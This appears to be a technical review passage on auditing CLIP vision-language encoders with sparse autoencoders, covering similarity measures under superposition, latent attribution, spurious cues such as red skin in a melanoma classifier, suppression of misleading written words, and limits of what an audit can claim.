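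Researchers often want to know whether two encoders represent the same concepts. Superposition complicates this, because common measures of similarity depend partly on how each encoder packs its concepts. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for two of them, representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment, which compare which pairs of images each encoder treats as similar. Let $A_a$ and $A_b$ be the matrices of concept directions in two encoders, and let $G = A^{\top}A$ list the overlaps between the directions within each one. If the concepts are uncorrelated and equally variable, both measures approach

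$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a G_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}$$

for a large number of images.

For example, two encoders might each represent the same four concepts in a plane, as two pairs of opposite directions. The first puts concept 1 opposite 2 and concept 3 opposite 4, and the second puts 1 opposite 3 and 2 opposite 4. Their overlaps agree only on the diagonal of $G$, which gives a similarity of $4/8 = 0.5$. Two other encoders, with four dimensions each, might represent four concepts at right angles but have only three in common. Their similarity is $3/4$, so the pair with fewer shared concepts gets the higher similarity. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with 1,000 concepts per network.

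A low similarity between a zero-shot CLIP model and its fine-tuned copy would therefore not prove that fine-tuning removed concepts, since it might only have rearranged them. But the distortion should be small between different CLIP models, because their embeddings differ mainly by the rotation that Gupta and colleagues found, which leaves $G$ unchanged. The problem is more likely in comparisons with DINO or supervised models, which may arrange their concepts quite differently.

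In Liu and colleagues' simulations, comparing latents instead of raw activations restored much of the lost similarity, even when the top-k autoencoders were trained separately. However, all concepts were equally common and the autoencoders had the correct number of active latents. Korznikov and colleagues also found that the top-k design worked almost perfectly under these conditions. Liu and colleagues' test on real encoders relied on a shared code. With separately trained autoencoders, the differences between seeds that Li measured would be added to any real difference between the encoders.

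## Auditing a robust vision-language model

A classifier trained on embeddings from a robust CLIP encoder can still rely on the wrong part of the image. Suppose a hospital trains a small classifier on CLIP embeddings to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions. If the harmless lesions in the training photographs tend to have redder surroundings, the classifier may learn to associate red skin with harmless lesions. Redness would then be a spurious cue, one that correlates with the correct label in the training data but isn't a reason for it. The audit has to find out whether the classifier relies on such a cue.

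An audit needs to show that the model relies on the cue, not just that the embedding contains it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026) separates the concepts a model encodes from those it relies on. For example, a system that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender without using it to make a decision. Moving an embedding along a concept's direction $a$ doesn't change the output of a linear classifier with weights $w$ if $w \cdot a = 0$, even when a probe can easily read the concept.

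### Where inspecting neurons goes wrong

The obvious way to start is to take the neurons with the largest weights and look at the images that activate them most. Suppose one of them responds to rulers, which doctors often place next to a lesion, and more weakly to red skin:

$$h_1 = 0.8\,z_{\text{ruler}} + 0.5\,z_{\text{red}}$$

Suppose 200 of 10,000 photographs show a ruler and 3,000 show red skin. A ruler raises a neuron's activation by 0.8, and red skin raises it by 0.5. The twenty photographs with the highest activation will all contain rulers, so the auditor will call this a ruler neuron. But red skin contributes 0.15 to the neuron's average activation, compared with 0.016 from rulers.

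Switching the neuron off can also mislead the auditor. If an image contains red skin at strength $z$, setting the first coordinate to zero lowers the reading along the unit direction $a$ from $z$ to $(1-a_1^2)z$. A direction that lies evenly across eight coordinates keeps seven eighths of its signal, so the predictions might hardly change, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores red skin. A legitimate concept, such as an irregular border, loses a quarter of its signal if its unit direction has a first coordinate of 0.5. Removing the whole direction $a$ would remove all of the linear signal for red skin at that point in the network, but also part of every concept whose direction overlaps with $a$. Inside the encoder, later layers may also recover the concept of red skin from other image patches.

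Joseph and colleagues tried to reduce CLIP ViT-B/32's reliance on the background when it classifies images from Waterbirds, a test set of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the group where the background misleads the model most, it gets only 22.4% right. Switching off neurons that respond to the background didn't change this figure in any layer. Switching off sparse autoencoder latents raised it to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when the researchers accepted small losses in the other groups. The percentages imply a group of 642 images, so the gains are 14 and 91 images, and the model still got nearly two thirds of the group wrong at the best setting.

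### Finding latents and naming them

*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete audit of this kind on CLIP models. It trained top-k autoencoders with 30,000 latents, 64 of them active per image, on the output of the last transformer block. Here $x$ is that output, $a_j$ is the activation of latent $j$, $v_j$ is its direction, $b$ is the decoder's constant term and $\varepsilon$ is the part of $x$ that the autoencoder does not reconstruct.

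To name a latent, they took the images that activate it most, averaged their embeddings in a second, smaller CLIP model, and looked for the closest of the many thousand class names in ImageNet-21k. If the closest name fitted badly, they treated the latent as unexpected. This method found latents for clip art, video game renderings, US states, watermarks and car logos, none of which is an ImageNet class.

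*MedConcept* (2026), which decomposes the embeddings of a medical vision-language model, assigns every latent to the most similar term in a list of clinical concepts. A latent for rulers or red lighting would then be named after a disease or symptom, which would hide the spurious cue from an auditor. *ConceptScope* (2025) avoids a fixed list by showing GPT-4o the images that most activate each latent of a CLIP ViT-L/14, with the active regions marked, and asking for a description.

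The regions where a latent activates can also mislead. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced latents of CLIP vision transformers to the patches that cause them to activate, which often differed from the patches where the activation appears. One latent seemed to represent "open mouth" but also needed eyes and a nose to activate, so "roaring face" was a better name. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats such descriptions as hypotheses to test, and an auditor should do the same.

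Many latents can't be given a useful name. In ViT-L/14, Dreyer and colleagues found 17,455 latents that were active in at least 20 images, but the top images for most of them had little in common. Latents that activated more strongly had more coherent top images, with a correlation of 0.75. The latents that can change a prediction most therefore tend to be easier to name, though an auditor can't assume this for any particular latent.

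### Attributing a score to latents

The next step is to find out which latents a prediction depends on. Let $y$ be the cosine between the image embedding and the text embedding $t$ of a class name. Dreyer and colleagues estimate how much $y$ would fall without latent $j$ by multiplying its activation by the gradient of $y$. Leaving out a rescaling step between the last block and the embedding, this comes to

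$$R_j = a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = a_j\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\left[\cos(v_j, t) - y\cos(v_j, x)\right]$$

The first cosine measures how well the latent's direction matches the text. A common shortcut called Logit Lens uses only this cosine. The second term accounts for the normalisation of the embedding. A latent also lengthens the embedding vector, which lowers that vector's cosine with everything else.

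The correction can change the sign. For example, an image might have $y = 0.3$ and a latent that supplies a tenth of the embedding's length. If the latent has a cosine of 0.05 with the text and 0.4 with the image embedding, then $R_j = 0.1 \times (0.05 - 0.12) = -0.007$. Under Logit Lens, this latent would count in favour of the class, but removing it would raise the score.

To test the attributions, Dreyer and colleagues switched off each image's ten highest-ranked latents one by one and tracked the image's similarity to the correct class name. They used ViT-L/14 and 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. The similarity averaged about 0.17 when they followed the attributions, 0.20 with Logit Lens and 0.25 in random order. Multiplying the Logit Lens value by the activation did about as well as the attributions in this test, but often did worse when they started with every latent off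 and restored the highest-ranked ones first. Activation alone was a poor guide to a latent's importance. In the two largest models, the most active latent seemed to add nothing to the score, perhaps because it represents something that nearly all images share.

The gradient is only a rough approximation for latents that make up much of the embedding. If a latent's contribution is half as long as the embedding and has cosines of 0.3 with the text and 0.5 with the image, the formula gives a drop in $y$ of 0.075, but removing the latent lowers $y$ by 0.127. An auditor can use the gradient to screen thousands of latents, then remove the few suspicious ones to measure their true effects.

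How well attributions identify important latents also depends on the images they are averaged over. When Dreyer and colleagues used random images instead of images of the class, attributions identified important latents less well than Logit Lens did. An audit of a melanoma classifier therefore needs attributions computed on images of skin lesions.

### Ambiguous words and dataset artefacts

Dreyer and colleagues then searched ViT-B/16 for latents that matter more than they should. For each ImageNet class, they computed the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of every latent's attribution over about 200 images of the class. They next collected images of other classes that nevertheless scored high for this one, and flagged latents with

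$$\frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} > 3$$

After checking the flagged latents by hand, they listed 76 cases of words with several meanings, such as "crane" for the bird and the machine, and 78 of compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat". Another 21 cases involved writing in the image, and 57 involved spurious correlations. Their benchmark also uses 50 artefacts that earlier work had found in ImageNet, and the 57 may include these. If so, the search found only seven new spurious correlations.

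The threshold can flag an attribution that is unusual but unimportant. Suppose a latent is active in only two of 200 class images, with an attribution of 0.01 in each. The standard deviation of its attribution is then about 0.001, so an attribution of 0.004 in a new image is enough to flag it, although the latent barely changes the score. Also requiring a minimum attribution size would remove such cases.

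The four groups also need different remedies. A picture of a construction crane matches the word "crane", so the problem is the prompt. Dreyer and colleagues measured how often a true image of the class scores higher than a misleading one. The table shows the change in this probability under better prompts, with standard errors.

| Type of failure | Template such as "an image of a…" | Longer class description | Both |
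|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | +0.02 ± 0.03 | +0.14 ± 0.03 | +0.15 ± 0.03 |
| Compound nouns | 0.00 ± 0.02 | +0.06 ± 0.02 | +0.06 ± 0.02 |
| Writing in the image | +0.06 ± 0.03 | +0.07 ± 0.04 | +0.12 ± 0.03 |
| Spurious correlations | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.01 ± 0.01 |

Better wording helps with ambiguity and with writing, but does nothing for spurious correlations.

They also compared text-based classifiers with linear classifiers trained on image embeddings and ImageNet labels. The trained classifiers did much better on ambiguous names and written words, while the text-based ones did much better on spurious correlations. A plausible explanation is that a classifier trained on labelled pictures of birds learns which kind of crane is meant, but also learns whatever else those pictures have in common. The sizes of the differences are harder to interpret because the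 test cases were not neutral. The ambiguous names entered the benchmark because text-based scoring had failed on them, which favours the trained classifiers. The 50 known artefacts come from ImageNet, whose labels the trained classifiers learned from, which favours the text-based ones. Still, the comparison shows that an audit of CLIP's zero-shot classifier doesn't carry over to a classifier later trained on the same embeddings.

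### Intervening on the red cue

The melanoma example comes from Dreyer and colleagues, who trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for skin lesions. They used 3,629 images of melanoma and 4,000 of other lesions from the ISIC 2019 collection. Two of the most influential latents responded to red or pink backgrounds and accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the attribution on average. The classifier treated red as evidence against melanoma.

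To confirm this, they doubled the red channel of the test images, up to the maximum pixel value. Accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The average of the two fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%, so overall accuracy would hardly have revealed that the classifier now missed twice as many melanomas.

The repair also used the latent. Among the non-melanoma images, Dreyer and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of those with little activation of the stronger red latent from the average of those with a lot. The result is a direction $u$. They then trained a new classifier on embeddings shifted at random along it:

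$$x' = x + \alpha\,(p - 0.5)\,u$$

with $p$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and $\alpha = 0.5$. Each shift changes the classifier's score by $\alpha(p-0.5)\,w\cdot u$, which is pure noise as far as the diagnosis is concerned, so training pushes $w \cdot u$ towards zero. With the new classifier, reddening the images lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. This is convincing because the repair changed embeddings and the test changed pixels, so the improvement can't come from testing with the same artificial shift that the classifier saw in training.

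The role of the background is less certain, because doubling the red channel also reddens the lesion, and a lesion's colour can be a legitimate clue. In the repaired classifier, the red latent even became evidence for melanoma, which Dreyer and colleagues consider valid if the latent refers to the lesion itself. Recolouring only the surrounding skin would show whether the background matters.

### Suppressing misleading words

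Joseph and colleagues used latents to suppress the influence of text in images, which affects CLIP models in general. For example, a CLIP model may classify a photograph of something else as a tiger if someone writes "tiger" across it. To find the latents responsible, they added words to images from 100 ImageNet classes and selected latents in the last layer of ViT-B/32 whose average activation rose by at least 1. They then included every latent whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with at least one of these, for a total of 495 out of 49,152 latents.

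The table compares accuracy, in per cent, on three sets of images that contain misleading words. Defence-Prefix is an earlier method that inserts a learned token before the class name and does not change the image encoder.

| | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Latents switched off | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Defence-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

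Switching off 1% of the latents lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. On the third set, the gain of 25 points is strong evidence that these latents carry much of the effect of written words. On the other two sets, the gains are only 6 and 4 points. The comparison doesn't include the same images without words, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the writing. A cosine of 0.2 is also a loose criterion, so some of the 495 latents probably represent other things. That may be harmless for a defence, but an auditor who wants to attribute the errors to written words would have to test the added latents separately.

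### Medical and moderation systems

Few audits so far have gone from a latent to a confirmed effect on the kind of system that is deployed. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers in medicine have documented many shortcuts in model behavior but hardly any of the mechanisms behind them. Fel and colleagues automatically identified spurious latents on chest X-rays, an encouraging result for the method, though not a test of CLIP. *MedConcept* mainly evaluates how well latents match clinical reports, which concerns what the model encodes.

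Other work audits the data or the model's behaviour instead. *Derm1M* (2025) uses CLIP-type dermatology models to detect non-clinical artefacts in images, which can reveal that an artefact is more common in one diagnosis than another. This does not show whether a classifier trained on those images relies on the artefact. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tests 18 CLIP variants for reliance on backgrounds, using versions of images that separate the factors involved. Such a test can establish reliance without latents, provided the auditor already suspects the right cue.

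Comparable audits seem to be missing for content moderation. LAION's detector for unsafe images consists of a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder and a small network on top. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that the detector's accuracy drops to 0% when an attacker knows the whole system and can change each pixel by up to 8/255. This shows that people can evade the detector, but it doesn't show whether the detector mistakes, say, bare skin in a medical photograph for unsafe content.

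### Kurtosis when there are no shifted data

Crabbé and colleagues suggest checking for outlier features when an auditor has no images from the conditions in which a model will operate.

A CLIP model with high kurtosis is more likely to be robust to shifts like those from ImageNet to sketches or new photographs, but the kurtosis doesn't indicate how robust it is. The evidence is limited because only seven of the 39 models in the published study were non-robust (three CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions and four supervised models). None of the seven had outliers, but even if they were a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to 35% of all non-robust models having them.

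Low kurtosis is even weaker evidence about a model's robustness. According to the published paper, most but not all of the robust zero-shot models have outliers, and fine-tuning can remove the outliers while leaving some of the robustness. A low value is therefore a reason to collect shifted images and test the model on them before relying on it, but it doesn't justify rejecting the model.

Kurtosis cannot show whether a classifier relies on spurious cues, because it depends only on the encoder's embeddings. The two melanoma classifiers use the same encoder and so have identical kurtosis, but one loses 20.6 points when the images turn redder and the other loses 5.1.

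### What an audit can claim

An auditor who finds a cue and confirms by intervention that a classifier relies on it has strong evidence, because one working example is enough to show reliance. The melanoma result would stand even if the red latent never appeared in another autoencoder, because the latent suggested what to change, but the drop in accuracy came from changing the images. The claim should be as specific as the test, which showed that doubling the red channel in these images lowers this classifier's accuracy on melanoma by 20.6 points.

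Finding no cue is much weaker evidence than finding one. Joseph and colleagues' top-k autoencoders left 22% of the variance unexplained in the last layer of ViT-B/32, and between 17% and 32% in other layers. A cue can matter even if it makes up only a small part of the unexplained variance. Suppose a classifier uses two independent concepts, a lesion's shape with 8% of the embedding's variance and a cue with 2%, and gives the cue twice the weight of the shape. Each then produces half of the variation in the classifier's score, because $2^2 \times 2 = 1^2 \times 8$, yet an autoencoder could miss the cue completely and still explain 98% of the embedding's variance.

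Unexplained variance is therefore only the first figure to report. The second should be the part of the classifier's score that comes from the remainder. If the autoencoder works on the same embeddings that a linear classifier reads, the score splits exactly:

$$w\cdot x = \sum_{\text{named}} a_j\, w\cdot v_j + \sum_{\text{unnamed}} a_j\, w\cdot v_j + w\cdot b + w\cdot\varepsilon$$

The auditor can average each term over melanomas and over other lesions and take the difference, which cancels the constant $w \cdot b$. If the average scores differ by 2.0, latents with a tested description might account for 1.3, latents that nobody could name for 0.4, and the remainder for 0.3. The audit would then have explained 65% of the difference. The unnamed latents are worth listing separately because the autoencoder has reconstructed their part of the embedding, but the auditor doesn't know what they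 represent.

Two cues can cancel out in an average, so the auditor should also train a classifier on $\varepsilon$ alone. If the classifier can predict the diagnosis, or detect a ruler or red skin, the dictionary has missed something relevant.

The auditor can also measure how sensitive the whole procedure is by training classifiers on data with a planted cue, such as a coloured sticker next to most of the harmless lesions, and having a colleague who doesn't know the cue run the audit. Finding 20 out of 20 planted cues would show, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 86% for cues of that kind and strength. The report on a real classifier could then state that the audit found no reliance on a spurious cue among the named latents and that 35% of the difference in score remains unexplained. It could also list which planted cues the same procedure caught or missed.
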